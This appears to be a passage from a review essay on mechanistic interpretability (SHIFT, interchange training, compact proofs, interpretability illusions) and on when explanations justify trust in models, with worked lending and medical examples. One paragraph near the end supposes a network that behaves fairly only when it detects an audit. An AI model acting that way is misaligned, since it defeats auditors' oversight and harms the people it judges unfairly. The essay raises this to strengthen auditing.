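This can be inaccurate in the early layers, so they combined the gradients at ten points along the way to zero.

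The resulting circuit contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then measured accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
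| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% means the answers do not depend on gender. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Concept bottleneck probing, a rival method, classifies each text by how close the model's representation of it is to a list of chosen concepts.

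With retraining, the repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although it never saw a label for a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining helped even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, presumably because the classifier could no longer use the features that carried gender and had to make better use of the rest.

The features seem to have been essential. Marks and colleagues also planned to have people judge individual neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. Features may not have this advantage over neurons everywhere. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons at locating variables, and research in 2026 has found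 neurons more interpretable than people had assumed.

Simpler remedies might also have worked. An engineer with balanced labels can train on them, which gives 93.0% accuracy. An engineer who only suspects a gender bias can swap "he" and "she" in the biographies to see whether the answers change, then delete names and pronouns before training. The baselines do not include that remedy. SHIFT's advantage is that nobody has to suspect gender beforehand, because a person inspecting the features should notice the unwanted signal. But Marks and colleagues built the training set around gender, so they already knew the fault. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for removing an unwanted signal this way than for discovering one.

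SHIFT cannot remove gender information that the autoencoders miss, and their errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) redrew the circuit for a Bias in Bios classifier with two other autoencoders, one of them specialised, and both versions still contained error terms that affected the result. In the original experiment, however, gender accuracy ended at 52.0%, which suggests that little of the bias remained.

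People can repair a model without a complete explanation of it. One circuit in the same paper, for making a verb agree with a distant subject, has 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it would be a poor basis for predicting what the model does in general. But a repair only requires people to find the harmful features, and they can measure the result directly. Measuring it takes some balanced data, though far less than training would.

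### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Engineers who already know a good algorithm for a task can try to build it into the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, do this with interchange intervention training. They assign each variable of the algorithm to a place in the network, swap values between runs during training, and correct the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. The quantity to reduce is

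loss(θ) = Σ CE(N's output on b with Z from s, H's output on b with Z from s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, Z is the variable, and the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s. Distributed alignment search reduces the same kind of loss, but it adjusts the mapping and leaves the network alone. Here the mapping is fixed and the weights change. Weights before the point of the swap receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run. If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the inputs in the sum.

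Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that already gives perfect answers. It decides whether two inputs are both true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1). In the intended algorithm, h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs "true". The network outputs "false" because its sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. A single training step on this swap made all 32 succeed without changing the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

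This low score is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. No input produces hidden values of 0.45 and 0.5 together, so the failure can occur only in an experiment. The network would also have scored 100% before the extra training under a different mapping, in which researchers swap the contribution of one input to the sum h₁ + h₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.55x₂ instead of swapping one neuron. The extra training made the network fit a particular mapping but did not make it more robust.

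### What the extra training gained

Larger experiments did show gains. In one, each picture had four handwritten digits, one in each corner. The top-left digit determined which of the others the network should report: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training pictures never had 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test checked whether the network could handle these combinations. Each digit was missing from only one of the three corners, so a person who had learned the rule would have no difficulty.

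The algorithm has one variable for each digit. Geiger and colleagues mapped these variables to the four quarters of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. They also swapped values between corners, for example by replacing the bottom-right representation with that of a 7 from the top left.

| Training method | Test accuracy | IIA, training pictures | IIA, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
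| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Also predicting the four digits (multi-task) | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Extra pictures made by cutting and pasting | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange training, no swaps between corners | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Interchange training | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training and multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

All six networks were over 99% accurate on the training pictures. Interchange training raised accuracy on the test from zero to 93.93%. Following the algorithm on familiar pictures did not explain the improvement, because the network trained without swaps between corners followed it almost perfectly on those pictures and still failed the test.

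Swapping activations between corners trains the later layers on the missing combinations, with the algorithm supplying the correct answers. Pasting a quarter of one picture into another provides similar training without intervening on activations, and this alone reached 90.90%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the rule to label new examples. Intervening on activations added about three percentage points, or five when combined with multi-task training.

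In the second experiment, a network reads a command that describes an object and produces a list of actions for reaching it on a grid. Geiger and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the whole list was correct.

| Training method | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | Longer action lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
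| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Interchange training | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Interchange training and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

The combination did best in every column and was the only one to make much progress on new directions. It still failed on most of the commands that required new directions or longer lists. This experiment had no equivalent of the cut-and-paste pictures, so it does not show how well a network could have done with data that is easier to produce.

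The third experiment trained BERT to judge how two sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" are related. Ordinary training gave about 90% accuracy. Interchange training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%, provided the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later. Cut-and-paste sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but a very low IIA.

A network can therefore generalise perfectly on a difficult test without representing the algorithm's variable where researchers look for it. It may solve the task in another way or store the variable somewhere else, since only interchange training rewards storing it in the chosen place. The extra sentences were enough for an engineer who cares only about this test. Knowing that a network follows a sound algorithm could give more confidence about inputs beyond the test, but the experiment did not try any such inputs.

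Other researchers have used the method where no simple algorithm is available. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes preliminary results in which the "algorithm" was a larger language model, and interchange training helped a smaller model imitate it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes and notes that different mappings can give different results. Nobody has an algorithm to build in for most of what a general-purpose language model does.

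### Proving a minimum accuracy

A network that does well on a test may still fail on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that accuracy cannot fall below a certain level. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

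There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can try them all. This is a valid proof, but it gets at least 64 times longer with every number added to the list. A shorter proof has two parts. One is a calculation on the network's weights that produces a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that for any network of this kind

b ≤ the share of lists on which the network is right

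Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Their short explanation of the network is that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so for the list 10, 11, 12, 13, about 71% of the attention goes to 13. The order of the list and the direct effect of the last number on the output hardly matter.

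Each part of this explanation saves work:

- *Attention takes a weighted average.* Suppose the largest number is 57, the last is 20 and the others are 12 and 30. If the network gets the answer right when either 12 or 30 fills the remaining places, a mixture of the two cannot make it wrong. The proof therefore needs to consider only lists with at most three different numbers.
- *Order hardly matters.* The proof can assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one.
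- *Small numbers get little attention.* The proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the most harmful member.

All three use what the paper calls pessimal ablation, which replaces an unexplained part with the value that does the most damage. The proof therefore has to allow for less damage when the explanation leaves out less.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
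|---|---|---|
| Try every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Grouping, with a crude limit on the last number's direct effect | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first use of the explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by a further 25 points. The networks are the same in every row.

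### How small errors add up

Part of this loss comes from combining worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number, y. The parts are 0 and 10 when y is 1, and 10 and 0 when y is 2. The score is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimum. In the example, this makes one part always 10 and the other always 0, so the proof can guarantee 10. In their networks, it raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

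The last row of the table is more worrying, because a crude limit on the direct effect of the last number made the guarantee worthless, even though that effect contributes almost nothing to the network's performance. Something similar happened with the four matrices that determine attention. Gross and colleagues could replace the product of the matrices with a much simpler matrix and make only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit they got on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

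Suppose that 100 unexplained effects each shift a score by 0.01 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1, in case they all shift the score the same way. The problem gets worse with depth. If every layer can at worst double an error that reaches it, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000 after 20 layers. To rule this out, researchers need to explain why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would not provide certainty.

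Among proofs of the same length, those that used a more faithful approximation of the attention matrix tended to guarantee a higher accuracy. In the clearest case, faithfulness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guaranteed accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a general way to evaluate mechanistic explanations. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. An accurate explanation raises this minimum, and a simple one shortens the proof. They cite further work on the method from 2024 and 2025.

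Testing would have given a better ordinary estimate of accuracy. Running one of these networks on 5,000 random lists gives a margin of about 0.019, enough to conclude that it is right at least 98% of the time, with a small chance that this conclusion is wrong. A proven accuracy of 95.31% still allows errors on about 787,000 lists. But the proof doesn't depend on a random sample, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. It also certifies particular lists and counts the rest as failures, so unlike random testing, it guarantees that an adversary cannot find an error among the certified lists.

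A guarantee like this is unlikely for a large language model soon. The paper covers one-layer networks and a toy task, and Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs produced no new insights. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku only roughly approximates the model, and a proof based on the worst case for all its errors would presumably guarantee nothing.

### Explanations that stop working on new inputs

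Anyone who uses an explanation to judge robustness must consider that it may match the network only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by simplifying part of a network and comparing the simplified version's answers with the original's on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Their main task was matching brackets. In a sequence such as ( [ ] { } ), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and scored them only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The networks' accuracy was perfect on new sequences with familiar structures, almost perfect on new structures, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

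The networks seem to have learned a sensible algorithm in which the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries, which here have 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of the second layer: keeping only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, replacing each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones, and making the head attend to only one position.

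With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar structures. On new structures it often differed from the original, which still got almost all of them right. Grouping the keys and queries led to a similar gap. These simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was enough for the easier sequences. But they lost some of the finer distinctions between depths, so the simplified network attended to brackets at the wrong depth, often two levels away. An eight-dimensional version failed on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

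By contrast, the simplified network that attended to a single position matched the original network on new structures but was slightly more accurate at greater depths. A researcher who trusted this simplification would have overestimated the original network's robustness.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer networks that predict the next character in computer code, training them on Java and testing them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages, and the difference was statistically significant. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was largest for tasks that need a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced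 agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

One possible cause is that the researchers chose the directions and groups using familiar inputs. Including unfamiliar ones might help, but only if someone knows which kinds to include. A simplification that keeps only the largest variations in the activations may also drop a property that varies little but is essential for rare inputs. The loan formula that ignores neighbourhoods would fail this way if the bank started lending outside average areas.

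The networks in these experiments were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might make the gaps larger, but they did not test this.

Anyone who uses an explanation to predict failures should check its predictions on the network itself. For bracket matching, the eight-dimensional simplification would have predicted failures that don't happen, and the simplification with a single attended position would have missed real ones. Missing real failures is more dangerous, because people are less likely to check a prediction that the network will work.

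A repair is less risky, because engineers change the network and can measure the result. SHIFT passed a real test, because the balanced biographies were a new kind of input for the profession classifier. But people judged the features mainly by the texts that activate them most strongly, and a feature that looks irrelevant in those texts could matter in others.

Interchange training can leave the same gap. Without swaps between corners, agreement between the digit network and its algorithm was 99.47% on the training pictures but 16.88% on the test pictures.

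A proof avoids the problem within its stated range because it must account for every difference between the simplification and the network. If the simplification discards something the network needs for rare inputs, the proven accuracy is lower. A proof guarantees nothing outside that range, so a proof about lists of four numbers does not cover lists of five.

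## How an explanation could justify trust

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network, so people who use one have to decide whether to trust it based on weaker evidence. An explanation can be part of that evidence. How strong it is as evidence depends on what they trust the network to do and on what the explanation leaves out.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust in relation to a contract, a particular behaviour that a person expects from a system. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts the risk of being wrong, so trust arises only when she has something to lose. The contract has to be explicit, because a credit-scoring network may be trustworthy for predicting who will repay but not for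 treating ethnic groups alike.

Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, we can imagine making the system better or worse at keeping the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change. Suppose a loan officer trusts a network because its interface looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good networks, so he may well be right. His trust is still unwarranted, because he would trust the network just as much if someone broke it. Likewise, distrust is warranted if it comes from the system's inability to keep the contract.

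Some philosophers say that we rely on objects, such as stools, and reserve "trust" for people, because nobody thinks a stool intends to hold them up. Jacovi and colleagues use "trust" for AI because users tend to attribute intentions to it. A bank that acts on a network's scores without attributing intentions to the network is relying on it, but the bank needs the same evidence as it would need to trust the network.

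Evidence for trusting a system can concern how it reasons or how it behaves. An explanation produces what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust only if the person understands the system's real reasoning and that reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from test results, a record of use or an expert's opinion.

### Explanations that mislead and explanations that warn

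An explanation can increase trust without justifying it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier that used race and gender to decide which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then used a program to generate a short list of rules as an explanation. The program chose rules that matched the classifier's outputs, left out race and gender, and favoured factors that people consider relevant, such as previous jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's own rules.

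The experts' trust was unwarranted because the program would have left out race whether or not the classifier used it. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a classifier on every case and still mislead. If all the defendants from one district are black and all the others are white, a rule about districts gives the same answers as a rule about race.

An explanation can also justify trusting a network less. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, a case based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. The X-rays of patients with Covid came from one dataset and those of patients without it from another, and the datasets differed in how much space appeared above the patient's shoulders. The network learned to use this difference, which helped it do very well on test images from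 the same datasets. If an explanation highlights the space above the shoulders, the hospital has a reason to trust the network less. This distrust is justified because the network does worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

### Five premises

According to the Stanford AI Lab post on causal abstraction, people can use a simple algorithm to answer questions about a network's fairness, robustness and safety if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. When an explanation is only approximately right, the argument needs more premises:

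1. The explanation matches the network to a stated degree, on stated inputs.
2. If the explanation is right, the network has the property that the user cares about.
3. The unexplained remainder, which is whatever the explanation omits or gets wrong, does not undo this property.
4. People will use the network on inputs of the same kind.
5. The user can check all this, or has good reason to rely on someone who can.

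If the first four premises are true, the network is trustworthy for the property in question. If the fifth is false, the user's trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust the network just as much if the other premises were false. The argument needs all five premises, so a user who is 90% sure of each, and has no reason to think that the truth of some makes the others more likely, can be only about 59% sure that all of them are true.

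### Whether a lending network uses ethnicity

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's network uses applicants' ethnicity. The network's only inputs are income, debt and postcode. The explanation is the formula score = 0.6 − debt/income − 2n, where n is the estimated share of neighbourhood loans that go unpaid.

To test premise 1, the auditor swaps the activations that carry n between applicants and compares the network's decisions with the formula's. If they agree 97% of the time, that figure applies only to the kinds of applicants and swaps she tried, and even among those, agreement could be much lower for the self-employed.

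Premise 2 requires a definition of "use", because a network may use ethnicity indirectly even if it never receives it as an input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose training data omit skin colour but include postcodes, which can reveal it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes the claim that postcode is a proxy for race from the causal claim that a credit-scoring model uses it as one. Whether the model's decisions are associated with race is a separate question.

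*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for whether a program uses a protected attribute by proxy. It does if one of its intermediate results can change the output and is strongly associated with the attribute in both directions, so that each predicts the other. If the association only had to hold in one direction, any input detailed enough to reveal race would count as a proxy, even if the program used it for something else.

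Suppose that 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that n is high for 200 applicants. If 180 of the applicants with a high n are from the minority, then n is high for 90% of minority applicants and 2.5% of the others. The variable n is then a proxy for ethnicity, although its label refers only to unpaid loans, and premise 2 is false. If only 40 of them are from the minority, n is high for 20% of both groups, so knowing whether it is high doesn't help predict an applicant's ethnicity. The formula is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs data about the applicants as well as an explanation of the network. She may also need legal advice, because the law sometimes allows a business to use a proxy that it needs.

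### What the formula leaves out

Assume that n is harmless, but suppose the network also correctly infers each applicant's ethnicity from the postcode and takes 0.04 off the score of anyone in the minority. The formula omits this step, yet its score is always within 0.04 of the network's. It predicts the wrong decision only for minority applicants it scores between 0 and 0.04. If a tenth of the minority is in this range, the formula is wrong about 20 of the 1,000 applicants. It predicts 98% of decisions correctly, but all 20 errors are for minority applicants whom the network refuses because of their ethnicity.

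For some properties, a close enough match guarantees that premise 3 is true. Suppose the auditor wanted to know only whether a large increase in debt lowers the score. Raising the ratio of debt to income by 0.1 lowers the formula's score by 0.1. The network's score is within 0.04 of the formula's both before and after, so it must fall by at least 0.02. But a close match cannot guarantee that the network does not use ethnicity, because even a very small effect of ethnicity on the score would count as use.

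The auditor therefore has to test the remainder itself. She can hold fixed the activations that carry the debt ratio and n, and replace the others with values from an applicant of a different ethnicity. In this example, the scores would move by 0.04. If 3,000 random replacements changed no decisions, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 replacements would change a decision. A regulator may accept that, but it is a weaker conclusion than she wanted.

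### New applicants and people who cannot check

New kinds of applicants can make premise 4 false, because an explanation that fits the network on familiar inputs may not fit it on unfamiliar ones. The world can also change while the network stays the same. For example, if members of the minority move into neighbourhoods with a high n, n becomes a proxy for ethnicity.

Another risk is that the bank reuses an explanation for a different task. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) studies how the language model Gemma represents race in hiring and admissions decisions. When the researchers swapped the part of the activations that represented race in hiring during admissions decisions, the results were close to random, but they could still use that part to reduce bias in admissions. A repair may therefore work on a new task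 even if the explanation behind it doesn't hold there.

Premise 5 is a problem for almost every applicant. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson may gain no intrinsic trust even from a simple decision tree if she doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as mainly producing insights for researchers and developers, not end users. Applicants therefore have to rely on the auditor, and their trust is warranted only if she would have found and reported a fault had there been one. If the bank pays her, chooses the tests and shows her only the explanation, she might also have approved a network that discriminates.

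### The objection from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that an explanation can be faithful and that its omissions are harmless. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, in which countless weak connections produce behaviour that nobody can work out from the parts. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could grasp would fill perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such an explanation were accurate, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out these cases, which is often where the risks lie.

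In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about size is weaker against an explanation of one property than against an explanation of a whole model. "The network uses the space above the shoulders" is short and true, however large the network is. Williams and colleagues also argue that the field is not reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and a mechanistic explanation need not start from the smallest parts. But neither reply is enough to defend premise 3. An explanation in terms of larger parts still leaves out exceptions, and an auditor who wants to show that a network never uses ethnicity has to know something about the whole network.

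Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and can be used, for example, to make a model more honest. This may be a better way to change behaviour, but a pattern across many neurons is also a summary. Anyone who relied on it to rule out a flaw would also need premise 3.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Explanations should support distrust more easily than trust, because even an incomplete one may reveal a flaw. The auditor can show that the network uses ethnicity by finding one mechanism that does so, but to rule this out she has to exclude every such mechanism, including any in the part of the network that remains unexplained.

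But the part of the network that an explanation omits can also cancel a flaw in the part it covers. If one path through the network takes 0.04 off the scores of minority applicants and another adds 0.04, an explanation that covers only the first path describes discrimination that is absent from the final scores. An intervention can also produce an effect that never occurs in normal use, as when a swap in GPT-2 activated a dormant direction. The Stanford AI Lab post treats a low interchange intervention accuracy as a warning sign when a network has to follow a particular algorithm for safety or fairness, but a low score can be a false alarm, as it was for the small network that scored 81.25%.

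The auditor should therefore confirm a suspected flaw on the network's actual decisions, for instance by changing only an applicant's postcode. After that, whatever the explanation leaves out of the network's computation no longer matters, because the decision already includes its effects.

A search that finds nothing can also support trust, provided that it would probably have found a flaw. Suppose the auditor starts out 30% sure that the network uses ethnicity. Her method detects this in 80% of the networks that do it, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the network uses ethnicity falls to

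0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If the method detects 20% of such networks, the probability falls only to about 0.26. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in networks and counting how many the method finds, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Reliability without explanation

A rival view is that good test results are enough to justify trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. If an opaque network detects a disease more accurately than a transparent one, a hospital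 that insists on transparency may miss more cases.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a version of this view for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. One good cup of espresso may be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too. Similarly, a scientist is justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

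- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement among models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge.

Scientists must also have reasons to think that these sources are reliable.

Even on this view, accuracy alone is not enough to justify trust. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the view to machine learning and discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its developers reported that it was about 95% accurate. Durán argues that facial features alone cannot justify the belief that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is, and that showing how the network works would not justify it either. This seems right, but an explanation could still have lowered trust by showing what else distinguished the two sets of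 photographs.

Vandenburgh thinks trust requires knowledge, which reliability does not guarantee. If 2% of patients have a disease, a network that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time without detecting anything. He argues that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, whereas the X-ray network's answer could have changed with the patient's position. A reliabilist can reply that the space above the shoulders matters only if it causes errors in practice. They can add that measuring accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients would reveal the first network's failure. Where conditions are stable and errors are common enough to count, the reliabilist seems to have the better case.

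### Where testing falls short

A test can target a particular contract, such as equal treatment of two ethnic groups. According to Jacovi and colleagues, passing the test warrants trust only if a network cannot pass without being able to keep the contract. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that could pass while breaking it. The bank uses postcodes to infer race, but hides this by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept. Suppose that half of each racial group is keen to borrow, and that the bank approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant ones from black postcodes. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, so comparing the rates does not reveal the discrimination. An auditor can still find it by examining how the bank's model works and identifying the step that separates white postcodes from black ones.

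Ruling out rare failures takes too many tests. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one decision in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 decisions without a failure. At 10,000 decisions a year, this would take 30 years. The bank can use an explanation to choose which applicants to test first, such as those with no income, for whom the formula divides by zero. But the explanation cannot replace the tests, because a short explanation is most likely to be wrong in rare cases.

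Past success is also weak evidence when conditions change. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that made the predictions accurate. More tests on old records would only have confirmed the predictions, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have asked why.

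Developers also update their models, and a good record applies only to the version that produced it. Reliabilism implies that a doctor should defer to a model that is more reliable than she is. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), which deals with changing data and updated models, concludes that greater reliability is not yet enough to settle disagreements between a doctor and a model.

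Finally, a system may behave well only when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. A lending network could likewise apply a fair rule to applications that look like an auditor's and a different rule to real ones. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the different rule.

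An explanation might reveal the variable that indicates whether the network is being tested. But researchers usually build and check explanations by running the network on test inputs, so the resulting account could be faithful but cover only the fair rule. To avoid this, they would have to include real applications among the inputs or work directly from the weights, which are the same in testing and in real use.

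## What studies of users and auditors have found

Researchers can measure whether an explanation leads people to rely on a system when they should. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this as a form of utility, distinct from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions.

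The results depend partly on who receives the explanation. End users, such as loan officers and applicants, see a summary that someone else prepared and usually have little time to read it. Auditors and developers can run the network on inputs they choose, change its activations and check the explanation's predictions. The best-known studies of end users tested simpler explanations, such as a visible formula or highlighted words, rather than mechanistic explanations of neural networks. Researchers have tested methods that examine a network's internals mainly on auditors' tasks.

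### People who could see the model's formula

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was linear, meaning that it multiplied each fact about a flat by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants could see the weights. This explanation was perfectly faithful, because the weights are the model's whole mechanism.

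The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups were given a model that used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and the two models gave the same price for all but one of the test flats. For each flat, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

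People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its weights, but they followed its predictions no more closely. This made their own estimates less accurate than they could have been, because on ordinary flats people would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

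The last two flats were a test of whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, which made the price far too high. People who could see the weights had the information to work this out, yet they stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who could not. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

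A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they met the model. This let the researchers calculate how far the model's advice moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the model's price, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simple model with visible weights as for the complex model with hidden weights. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

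Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked how unusual the flat was. People in the third experiment had already considered each flat on its own. The researchers tested this suspicion in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned.

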